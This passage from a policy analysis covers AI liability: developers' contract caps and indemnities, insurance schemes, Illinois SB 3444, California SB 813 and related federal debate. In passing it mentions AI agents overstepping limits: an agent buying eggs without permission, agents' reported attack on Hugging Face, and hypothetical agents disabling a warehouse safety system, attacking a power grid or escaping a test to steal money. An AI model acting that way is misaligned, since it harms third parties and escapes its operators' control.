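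| Offshore oil | Drilling contractors | The operator, up to its assets | Interior Department | Coastal businesses and residents |

Limiting liability most plausibly improved safety in the case of older aircraft, because the people who lost the right to sue controlled the plane and had their own lives at stake. By contrast, a fishing business on the Gulf coast could do nothing to prevent a blowout, so limiting its claims could not make it more careful. Congress made a similar distinction in the aircraft law by leaving people on the ground free to sue.

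Regulation requires a minimum level of care regardless of liability. A pilot must have the plane inspected, and a hospital must employ licensed doctors. Removing liability would probably have larger effects in an industry with few binding rules. Helland and Tabarrok caution that their finding may not apply elsewhere, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of information about safety.

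Insurance probably explains much of the weak response to malpractice caps, so medicine may be a poor guide to how firms that pay their own damages would respond. A company with a large deductible, or with no insurance for the loss, would notice a change in damages immediately.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

A frontier developer would probably react more strongly to a liability cap than an insured doctor does, because it would have to pay for most of a catastrophe itself. But Zabinski and Black's estimate of 10 to 15 per cent can't be treated as a minimum for AI, because it concerns frequent injuries in hospitals and only part of the damages. A firm gets little feedback about whether its precautions work against a harm that may never have happened before. The response also depends on which precautions a cap makes unprofitable, as the earlier worked example showed.

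The aircraft result could apply to some businesses that deploy AI. A bank that cannot sue the developer has more reason to test a model before letting it approve loans, and it can restrict what the model does. But the bank usually cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, and many of the people it might harm are not its customers.

Whether the developer still controls the model also matters. The maker of a 20-year-old plane could do little to improve it, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct a fault for every user at once. Ending that developer's liability would therefore remove an incentive to fix faults that the aircraft law left mostly intact. A developer that has published its model's weights is closer to the aircraft maker's position, but it chose to publish them, and protection from liability that applied from the first day would weaken its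 reasons for testing the model beforehand.

Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where suppliers might withdraw as DuPont did. They expect this where a large company sells a general-purpose input to many industries, its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and nobody can predict the harm well enough to divide the risk by contract. A frontier developer that sells medical start-ups access to its model fits this description. If a start-up failed after its chatbot had injured patients, the patients' lawyers would seek damages from the developer. The developer might then ban all medical uses, and patients would lose any good products along with the dangerous ones.

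The comparison is weaker for the leading makers of AI chips. DuPont could stop supplying implant makers at almost no cost, but a company that earns most of its money from AI would be more likely to raise its prices or demand indemnities than to give up its main business. Withdrawal is more plausible for a cloud company or software supplier that earns little from risky AI customers. DuPont also could not have made Vitek's implant safe by improving its polymer, whereas a developer can often make the products built on its model safer by changing the model. The argument for the 1998 law therefore applies better to chip makers than to developers.

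No study appears to have measured how AI developers' safety spending responds to liability. Economists could not easily repeat the hospital comparison, because a hospital in Texas works under Texas law, while a developer sells the same model in every state. If a tenth of a model's potential victims lived in a state that abolished liability, the developer's expected damages would fall by only about a tenth, and it would be unlikely to train a less safe model for that state. There are also very few frontier developers to compare. Researchers could ask the companies how they would respond, but a firm that wants protection has a reason to exaggerate how much lawsuits discourage it. A law that applied only above a certain model size would allow a comparison like the one made when aircraft reach 18 years old, provided that enough developers had models close to the threshold and did not choose their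 size to avoid the law.

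## AI contracts and insurance: how companies already limit what they owe

AI developers already cap much of their liability without legislation, through the standard terms customers accept when they sign up. Those terms can't limit claims by people who never agreed to them, but they can require a customer to reimburse the developer for such claims.

### What business customers agree to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost data. Both limits apply even if the customer proves negligence or relies on strict product liability.

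OpenAI used the same 12-month cap in its Services Agreement of May 2025, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The version that replaced it on 1 January 2026 kept the exception, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. Anthropic's cap has no such exception, though it applies only as far as the law allows. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also ruled out any liability for test versions of its products.

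The main promise developers make in return is to indemnify customers against claims over copyright and other intellectual property. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Google, IBM, Adobe and OpenAI among the companies that offered such an indemnity by the end of 2023. If a novelist sues a business over text a model generated, the developer defends the case and pays any damages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caps the amount it owes under this indemnity.

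OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the protection if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, switched off a filter or safety feature, altered the output, or fine-tuned the model with files it had no right to use. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer's changes or from combining the output with other companies' technology. Both companies exclude trademark claims over the commercial use of an output.

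Google Cloud, which is both a developer and a large hosting provider, indemnifies customers against claims over its training data and over outputs. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* show that the output indemnity applies only to paid use and ends if the customer keeps using an output after the rights holder complains. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) listed only Google's own models, such as Gemini, as covered on its main platform for developers. A customer running another company's model on that platform would have needed a separate indemnity from that company.

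Customers also give indemnities. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they supply or to uses that Anthropic prohibits. OpenAI's 2025 agreement went further and made customers cover any third-party claim related to an application they had built on its models. The cap does not apply to these indemnities, so a small software firm could owe far more than it paid in fees.

Google's cloud terms for American government buyers, as published by the reseller Carahsoft, similarly make the customer cover claims arising from prohibited uses. In October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Google extended its ban on high-risk activities to AI agents.

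### What consumers agree to

Consumers accept even lower caps. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the past 12 months. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the limit at the greater of $100 and six months of payments. ConductAtlas quotes a Google cap of the greater of $200 and 12 months' fees, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

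Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover so little. A class action would let many users share the legal costs, but OpenAI's terms prohibit class actions and send most disputes to private arbitration. Mandatory consumer law may override some of these limits.

OpenAI's consumer terms require only businesses to indemnify the company, whereas Anthropic's require every user to do so. As Anthropic's terms are worded, a private person whose agent damaged a stranger's computer system could have to cover the company's legal costs and any damages it owed, with no stated limit.

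### A $10 million accident

Suppose a food company pays a developer $200,000 a year for an AI agent and builds it into the software that runs its warehouse. The agent wrongly switches off a safety system, and the resulting fire causes $10 million in losses. The food company loses $2.5 million in stock and $1.5 million in profits. A neighbouring business, which has no contract with either firm, loses the other $6 million.

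The food company can't claim its lost profits, and the cap cuts the rest of its claim from $2.5 million to $200,000. Under OpenAI's terms, the company could seek the full $4 million if it proved gross negligence.

A contract binds only the parties that agree to it, so the neighbour can still claim $6 million and doesn't have to go to arbitration. It must prove its case under ordinary law, but if a court finds both firms jointly and severally liable, the neighbour can collect the whole amount from either. The final cost to each firm then depends on which one the neighbour sues and whether the indemnity applies.

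| What the neighbour does | Developer bears | Food company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Collects from the food company | $0.2m | $9.8m |
| Collects from the developer, with no indemnity | $6.2m | $3.8m |
| Collects from the developer, with an indemnity | $0.2m | $9.8m |

The first row assumes that the cap also limits any share of the $6 million that the food company could recover from the developer. In the second row, the same cap would stop the developer from recovering more than $200,000 from the food company.

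The third row follows from OpenAI's 2025 wording, because the food company had built its own application. The result is less clear under Anthropic's terms. An agent acts on the customer's instructions, which count as inputs, so the two firms could dispute whether the claim was "related to" those inputs. Neither set of terms expressly cancels the customer's indemnity if the developer was negligent.

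If the food company has only $3 million left after the fire, it can't pay the whole indemnity, and the developer must bear at least $3 million of the neighbour's loss itself.

### Should customers carry these losses?

The main objection to these terms is that they leave losses with firms that cannot change the model. Suppose 1,000 customers each face a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $4 million because of a flaw in an agent, and the developer could halve that chance by spending $5 million a year. That spending would prevent $20 million of expected losses a year, but with a cap of $200,000 per customer it would save the developer only $1 million a year in payments, so the developer has no direct reason to do it.

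Defenders of the caps can reply that customers will pay for a safer product. Each customer in the example would save $19,000 a year, so the developer could raise the $200,000 fee by several thousand dollars and profit from the improvement. This works if customers can tell that the agent has become safer. A bank with its own engineers might be able to test it, but a small company probably could not.

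Customers also control how they use the model. The food company could have required an employee to approve any change to a safety system. OpenAI's terms make customers responsible for what its agents do, including purchases, and require them to provide oversight suited to the possible consequences. Under these terms, the reporter whose agent bought eggs without permission would be responsible for the purchase.

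A cap can also keep prices fair between customers. A developer may charge a greeting card company and a chemical plant the same fee. If the developer had to pay all their losses, it would need to inspect each customer's business or charge the card company for the plant's risk. The plant's owner already knows what could go wrong and can decide how much to let an AI agent do there.

These replies are convincing when the customer gave the agent too much access, but weaker when the accident comes from a hidden flaw in the model. Developers accept uncapped liability under their copyright indemnities, and many of the claims covered depend on training data that only the developer chose. The same reasoning would support higher caps for dangerous behaviour that results from training, although physical damage may be larger and harder to predict than copyright damages.

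The neighbour, by contrast, receives no discount for bearing the risk. If the indemnity makes a solvent customer pay the neighbour's claim, the customer has a reason to demand a safer model. A customer close to bankruptcy has little reason to care, but then the developer must pay the neighbour itself. The indemnity weakens safety most when the customer can pay the claim but cannot judge how safe the model is. Some American bills would void such indemnities.

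### When insurers make firms safer

The food company could buy insurance against its $9.8 million loss, if the policy does not exclude damage caused by AI. If it does, neither the contract nor the insurance would cover the loss, and the company might be unable to pay the neighbour.

Insurance could also make accidents less likely. According to Trout, this depends on whether the insurer's efforts to reduce claims outweigh the drop in the firm's own care once it is insured.

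The effect of insurance on a firm's care depends on how much the firm would have paid without it. A developer with $20 billion in assets could not pay for losses above that amount anyway, so a policy that covers only those losses does not weaken its incentive to take care, and anything the insurer does to prevent them is a gain. A policy that pays from the first dollar does discourage care, and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses have to make up for that.

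An insurer can inspect a firm, set conditions for cover, reject a claim if the firm broke those conditions, and pay for safety research. But Trout cites critics who documented insurers underpricing risk to win customers, failing to coordinate with one another, or encouraging firms to comply superficially and hide information. An AI insurance policy that requires an audit could fail in the same way if the developer only has to produce documents.

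He expects insurance to help most where the victims are third parties and the losses are catastrophic, partly because people tend to underestimate the risk of rare disasters. He sees this bias in the frontier AI industry, which has many young companies and overconfident founders. He notes that one company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, much as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's, and that no single company has enough reason to prevent this.

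### Would this work for frontier AI?

An insurer could learn little about catastrophic risk from past losses. Suppose it covers five developers for ten years. If each has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster, there is a 60 per cent chance that none occurs. If each has only a 0.1 per cent yearly chance, that rises to 95 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would barely help the insurer distinguish careless developers from careful ones, even if the careless ones were ten times as likely to cause one.

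The insurer would have to base its premiums on what it learned from inspecting the companies. It could test safeguards, review security and investigate near misses. A developer might be reluctant to reveal this information, particularly if the insurer also covered its rivals.

Competition among insurers could weaken these efforts. Suppose $20 million of research would reduce expected claims by $60 million across five developers. An insurer covering all five would pay for the research. If five insurers each covered one developer, each would save only $12 million, so none would pay for it alone. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to use research that another had paid for.

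Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual, meaning one owned by its policyholders. A monopoly could overcharge, but a mutual would have less reason to, because the companies paying the premiums would own it. They would also have more reason to watch one another than nuclear operators do. In a mutual with five equal members, each would bear a fifth of another's insured loss, compared with about one ninety-fifth in the American nuclear pool. However, the members might agree on lenient rules for themselves.

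Trout doubts that such an insurer would appear without a legal requirement to buy cover. He prefers a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks to a broad one that includes routine losses. The size of the policy matters because an insurer gains only from preventing losses that it would have to pay. In the earlier example, raising spending on precautions from $80 million to $400 million lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.4 percentage points. An insurer with a $500 million policy would save only $2 million a year on average, so it has little reason to push for the precautions, whereas an insurer with a $50 billion policy would save $200 million.

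He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that a firm sets up to insure only itself. With a captive, the developer still bears its own losses, and no outside insurer has a stake in checking its safety. Victims may, however, be able to reach money held in a captive more easily than the firm's other assets.

Trout's employer could benefit from compulsory insurance, although it did not fund his research. He explains why a mutual insurer might inspect developers well, but not where it would find $50 billion after an accident.

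### The government as insurer of last resort

A government could cover losses that private insurers will not. It would agree to the cover before an accident, unlike a bailout, and could charge developers for it. Reddy and Tran disagree about whether taxpayers should carry this risk, but the effect on safety depends mainly on how large a loss must be before the cover starts and how the government sets the fee.

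Suppose the developer with $20 billion in assets pays the first $20 billion of any accident and the government pays the other $80 billion. The government charges a yearly fee equal to its expected payments. The table shows the developer's expected yearly costs in millions of dollars.

| Spending on care | Expected losses the developer pays | Government fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
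| 80 | 100 | 400 | 580 |
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 500 |

The developer now faces the full social cost of an accident and chooses to spend $400 million on care. The government could miss almost a quarter of the resulting reduction in its risk when setting the fee and still persuade the developer to spend this much. Going from $80 million to $400 million costs the developer an extra $320 million and saves it $80 million in its own losses. The fee must therefore fall by more than $240 million to make the change worthwhile, while the government's risk falls by $320 million.

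If the government charged a flat fee of $400 million, the developer would spend only $80 million on care, the same as without the scheme. Victims would be better off because they could collect all their losses instead of a fifth of them. If government cover started at $500 million, as it can for rocket launches, the developer would spend nothing on care under a flat fee.

The fee's main purpose would be to make the developer take care. Collecting $80 billion to pay for a disaster would take 1,000 years at $80 million a year, so taxpayers would almost certainly pay for an early accident.

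The government would face the same shortage of loss data as a private insurer, but it wouldn't lose customers to a competitor if it set the fee badly. Developers would lobby for lower fees, and the taxpayers bearing the risk might not notice it until an accident. The American nuclear and launch schemes have both had trouble measuring or pricing risk. If a government wanted AI fees to reflect risk, it would need inspectors with access to the models and enough independence to raise a developer's fee.

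## Illinois Senate Bill 3444: a shield for catastrophic harm

A statute, unlike a contract, can take away the claims of people who never agreed to it. The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as Senate Bill 3444, would have barred claims against frontier developers over some of the worst accidents their models might cause. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 4 February 2026. OpenAI backed it, Anthropic opposed it, and it stalled in committee.

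### Which developers and which harms

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computational operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. PPC Land (2026) reports Wired's view that this definition would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Only a company that has trained such a model, or started to, could use the shield, so most businesses that deploy or host these models would get no protection. It is less clear whether fine-tuners would be protected, because the bill doesn't say whether a small amount of extra training makes someone the developer of another company's model.

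After a catastrophe, victims could therefore still sue the smaller firms that used the model, but not the company that trained it. This is the reverse of nuclear channelling, which directs claims to a plant owner with compulsory insurance. The bill leaves open whether a business that deployed the model and paid victims could recover any of that money from the developer.

The shield applies only to a "critical harm", which must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused the harm or "materially enabled" it. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

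The table applies these tests to a developer that was negligent but had published its documents. The events are invented.

| Event | Critical harm? | Can victims claim from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use the model to make a biological weapon that kills 150 people | Yes | No |
| The weapon kills 50 people and seriously injures nobody else | No, too few victims | Yes |
| The weapon kills 50 people and seriously injures another 50 | Yes | No |
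| An AI agent attacks a power grid on its own and does $2bn of property damage | Yes | No |
| Criminals direct the same attack step by step | No, because people were in control | Yes |
| Doctors follow the model's wrong advice on doses and 150 patients die | No, neither route applies | Yes |

The bill treats the two grid attacks oddly. It shields the developer when an agent attacks on its own, even though the developer may be the only party that could have prevented the attack. Yet it leaves the developer open to lawsuits when criminals direct the attack and share the blame with the developer.

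### What the developer has to publish

The first document is a safety and security protocol. It summarises how the developer tests for critical harms, which thresholds it uses to judge danger, how it reduces the risks, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it monitors deployed models. The second is a transparency report, due when the model is released, that summarises the test results and what the developer did in response. The developer can redact both to protect security or trade secrets.

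The bill sets no minimum level of safety. The developer chooses its own thresholds and describes what it "may" do when they are reached. It must state whether it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use any. It must follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so a developer that promised to monitor for misuse but stopped after release could argue that it was still protected.

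A developer can also qualify without meeting these requirements separately for each model. It needs no new documents if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capability or risk from a model it has already evaluated. If it already has a similar protocol, it can commit to the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models or sign an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the models for research and testing and allow the government to release information about models already on the market. The agency doesn't have to approve anything. If the agency found a dangerous flaw, the developer would keep the shield unless its response amounted to recklessness.

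Complying with another state's similar law would also qualify a developer for the shield. The largest developers could therefore have gained it with little extra work. According to another frontier AI bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the major developers already publish "frontier artificial intelligence frameworks" voluntarily.

If the accident in the earlier worked example counted as a critical harm, the shield would remove the developer's financial reason to spend $80 million a year on care, and the accident could become twice as likely. A developer that spent nothing would still risk liability, because knowingly ignoring a serious danger could be reckless. But the shield would cover a developer that failed to notice a danger it should have noticed. This gives developers some reason not to search thoroughly for dangers, although the duty to describe their testing and publish the results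 gives them some reason to do so.

### Why protection begins as harm grows

Suppose a developer fails to run a test of its safeguards that a reasonable company would have run. Its protocol never promised that test, and the developer doesn't realise that the safeguards are weak. Terrorists use the model to make a biological weapon that kills 150 people. If damages are $10 million per death, families who prove negligence and causation could ordinarily recover $1.5 billion from the developer, but under SB 3444 they recover nothing from it.

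If the weapon kills 50 people and seriously injures nobody else, the shield does not apply and the developer owes $500 million. With n deaths, no other serious injuries and little property damage, its liability in millions of dollars is

10n if n < 100, and 0 if n ≥ 100

The developer would owe $990 million for 99 deaths but nothing for 100. A $1 billion cap would leave the families of the 100 with $1 billion, whereas SB 3444 takes away their whole claim and creates no fund to replace it. In the nuclear and launch schemes, by contrast, protection generally begins only after the company or its insurers have paid.

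The sudden drop can also discourage precautions that limit the size of a disaster. Suppose the attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and a monitoring system that costs $2 million a year would catch it early enough to reduce the deaths from 150 to 50. Under ordinary liability, the system lowers the developer's expected damages from $15 million a year to $5 million, so it is well worth buying. Under SB 3444, it raises them from zero to $5 million, which would discourage the purchase, although fear of scandal might still persuade the developer to pay for the system, and a deliberate refusal could count as recklessness.

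The risk of bankruptcy and the gaps in ordinary insurance are reasons to cap liability, or to provide government cover above a certain amount, but they don't justify letting a developer with $20 billion pay nothing towards a $1.5 billion loss.

### OpenAI's case for the bill

OpenAI gave two main reasons for supporting SB 3444. Spokesperson Jamie Radice said approaches like it focus on what matters most, which is reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use them. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified for the bill. PPC Land reports that she warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" that could cause friction without making AI much safer, and said state laws could help if they led towards a common federal system.

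The clauses on equivalent rules serve this second aim. They would have let a developer use one set of safety documents in several places, and the whole act would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. But Illinois could accept another state's safety report without taking away victims' claims. The shield would have made the law less uniform, because developers would have owed damages for negligence in other states but not in Illinois.

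The bill would also have covered only a small part of developers' exposure, because Illinois has about 4 per cent of the American population and courts elsewhere could apply their own law. It mattered more as a model for national law. OpenAI said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The Trump administration had asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since opposed broad federal preemption of this kind (thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

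OpenAI also said it wanted Illinois to enforce its framework with penalties similar to those in California and New York. The bill as introduced contained no penalties; it made a false certification to the attorney general a violation but set no fine.

### Anthropic and the other critics

Anthropic opposed the protection, although it would probably have qualified for it. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations in the United States, said that transparency laws should hold companies accountable and not give them "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" is too strong, since the bill left claims over smaller accidents and reckless conduct in place, but the description is fair for a catastrophe in which the developer was merely negligent.

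Anthropic instead backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261. According to Munis, it would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, create a system for reporting incidents, and make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, half the number in SB 3444, and meeting it triggers a report rather than immunity.

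Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators write bills that would increase developers' liability, told Munis that SB 3444 offered near total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Negligence law already protects developers that take reasonable care, so in negligence cases the shield mostly helps careless ones.

OpenAI's side has a partial answer. A jury that has heard about 150 deaths may decide in hindsight that a careful company was negligent. Some courts might also apply strict liability. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Munis that fault typically does not matter when a company does something highly dangerous. Even a developer that wins can spend heavily on lawyers, as DuPont did over jaw implants.

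A narrower law could address these problems by protecting only developers that show they took reasonable care. Protection under SB 3444 doesn't depend on reasonable care. The bill also wouldn't reliably spare developers legal costs, because victims could still allege recklessness and demand internal records. It doesn't specify which side has to prove the developer's state of mind. Lior expects intent to be very hard to prove, so few victims would win if the burden falls on them.

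Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested to Politico that the state should require AI companies to carry insurance, because insurers would then try to assess the real risks. SB 3444 would have weakened the incentive to buy insurance, since a developer with no liability for a catastrophe has little to insure. Weil was also wary of copying the nuclear scheme. He said experts broadly agree on which rules prevent a nuclear disaster but have no such agreement about AI, so government coverage without matching regulation would amount to giving up on reducing the risk.

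The bill appears to have been unpopular. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI project, told Wired that 90 per cent of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The group opposes the bill, and the question as he described it left out the conditions for the exemption.

### What Illinois passed instead

By April, the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, had written to Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief and that Illinois would continue to hold companies responsible for negligence.

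The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate moved the bill to the committee on AI and social media on 18 February. The Senate gave the committee a deadline of 27 March and extended it three times. On 22 May, the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, where it had started, without a recorded committee vote. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

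Lawmakers passed a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed, according to the Daily Herald. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2028 they must publish transparency reports and pay for a yearly outside audit, a requirement that McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* calls the first of its kind.

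Only the state can enforce SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the California and New York laws also give individuals no right to sue over a violation. This restriction is a much smaller limit than the one in SB 3444. A family could not sue a developer for skipping its audit, but the restriction alone would not prevent an ordinary negligence claim over a death.

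### Did the laboratories ask Washington for an exemption?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed a liability exemption for AI labs when he appeared before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* quotes him as saying the government should not "give these labs a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said the labs wanted to slow down together and have the government waive their liability in return. He argued that the best guarantee of safety was to make them liable for what they build.

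He repeated the claim on CNBC on 21 September. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he accused the laboratories of warning of a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world while seeking a "liability shield". He also held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

Amodei had proposed a slowdown three days before the hearing, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But the waiver he requested was from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) and the New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* both describe it as permission for rival laboratories to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. FedScoop quotes the essay as requesting "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

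In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. An antitrust waiver would protect the companies from penalties and lawsuits over their agreement to slow down, but not from lawsuits by people injured by their models.

Bessent's claim better fits OpenAI's position in Illinois. OpenAI had supported a shield against claims for catastrophic harm, but it was in a state bill that had stalled four months earlier and that Anthropic had opposed. By referring to "these labs" as a group, Bessent combined another company's antitrust request with OpenAI's support for the bill.

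Under the care model, his case for liability is also weakest for an extinction-level event, the example he used on CNBC, because no company could pay the damages and nobody would be left to sue. He added that the laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, which is why Amodei wanted a joint limit.

Members of the administration's AI task force, which President Trump created in October, at first took a position similar to Bessent's. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair, pointed to existing product liability law as one way to hold developers accountable. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop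 on the Beat’* (2026).

In November the task force considered some legal relief after all. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes options for letting banks, energy companies and other critical businesses report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report that the relief would last 12 months at first and was meant to encourage AI companies to report incidents too.

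The accounts differ on who would benefit, but restraint by regulators leaves victims' claims intact, so it is closer to a penalty exemption than to the Illinois shield.

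## California's SB 813 and similar bills: legal protection in exchange for outside checks

Under the Illinois bill, a developer could have earned its protection with documents it wrote itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a stricter exchange, in which a private body must first check how safely the developer works. California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind in February 2025, but almost all of the legal protection had been removed by the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026.

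### How a developer would earn a certificate

In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses private bodies that have the necessary technical and legal skills and are independent of the AI industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer that wants protection chooses a body and gets a certificate if it meets that body's standards. The body then audits the developer once a year.

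While the developer held the certificate, nobody could sue it in tort, the law of wrongful injuries, over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the fraudster in tort but not the developer. The developer would remain liable for its own use of the model, so if a model escaped during a test and stole money, the victims could still sue the developer. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection law would also survive.

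A developer loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The body that certified it can also withdraw the certificate if the developer stops meeting the standards. The commission audits these bodies and can revoke a body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations. Every developer that body had certified then loses its protection.

The commission has no general power to write rules. Ball worries that a single regulator would face pressure from developers and professions that AI threatens, such as law. He prefers licensing several bodies, which could compete on cost and try different methods. One might specialise in models with published weights.

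### Should developers pay for misuse?

Ball compares AI with older technologies that almost everyone relies on. A phone company does not pay the victims of telephone fraud, and a power company does not pay for crimes people commit with a computer, though it does pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire. Ball wants the same division for AI developers, because people will use AI in almost everything they do and a court could find almost any misuse foreseeable.

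He also expects plaintiffs to sue the wrong companies. Manus, an AI agent from the Chinese startup Monica AI, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had used Manus carelessly and injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, whether or not it was to blame. Judges and juries without technical expertise would then set the industry's first safety standards, in whatever order the cases reached court.

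The comparison with telephones has a weakness, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and, at least when it runs the model itself, can monitor for customers who make them. Ball lists such monitoring among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. Under the least-cost avoider principle, that is a reason to keep the developer liable for some misuse.

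Ball points out that only about half of the money that courts award in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But his scheme, unlike that programme, has no fund to compensate victims. Someone harmed by misuse could claim only from the person who misused the model, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

### How demanding could the standards be?

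Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer will join only if the extra care the standards require costs less than the lawsuits it would otherwise face. Suppose all the harm in the earlier worked example comes from misuse. Without a certificate, the developer with $20 billion in assets pays $180 million a year. With one, it pays only for the required care, so it would accept a $150 million standard but not a $400 million one. The $150 million standard would probably still improve safety, since the developer would otherwise spend $80 million on care. But if an accident happened anyway, victims would get nothing from the developer instead of up to $20 billion.

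A developer that could pay for all the harm has a yearly cost of $500 million without a certificate. It would accept a standard requiring $400 million of care if no other were available. If a rival body required only $80 million, the developer would switch, and the accident would become five times as likely.

These figures leave out some benefits. An auditor may notice a danger the developer missed, and with a published standard the developer knows in advance how much care is enough. Ball also expects corporate customers to value the certificate, which could lead developers to accept stricter standards than the threat of lawsuits alone would justify.

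Weil and Arnold also object that such a safe harbour would be historically unusual, and that developers can already use outside checks in court as evidence of reasonable care.

### Certifiers that compete for clients

Ball's main safeguard against lenient certifiers is the power to revoke their licences. Suppose Company A and Company B both choose the most lenient certifier, and Company B's model causes a disaster. The commission can then revoke the certifier's licence, which would end Company A's legal protection too. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that approves careless rivals.

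The commission might hesitate to use this power. Frontier developers are so few that one body could certify most of them, and revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct. He does not say whether the victims of the disaster could then sue. If the developers lost protection only for later accidents, Company B would owe those victims nothing unless it had been at least grossly negligent.

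Experience with other auditors suggests that it matters who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment there in which some factories had randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and knew that others would recheck their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Rechecking would be harder for AI, because no instrument measures how dangerous a model is.

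Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would weaken personal ties, but certifiers could still fear losing clients.

### How SB 813 changed

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version of the bill in which certification by a private body created a legal presumption that could protect a developer sued over a certified model. The bill was directly linked to Ball's proposal through Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

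By January 2026, SB 813 centred on a new state commission for AI standards. EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* describes the standards as voluntary and reports that the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, would pair SB 813 with AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors.

The legislature later dropped the commission as well. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, called "independent verification organizations", but does not require companies to hire them.

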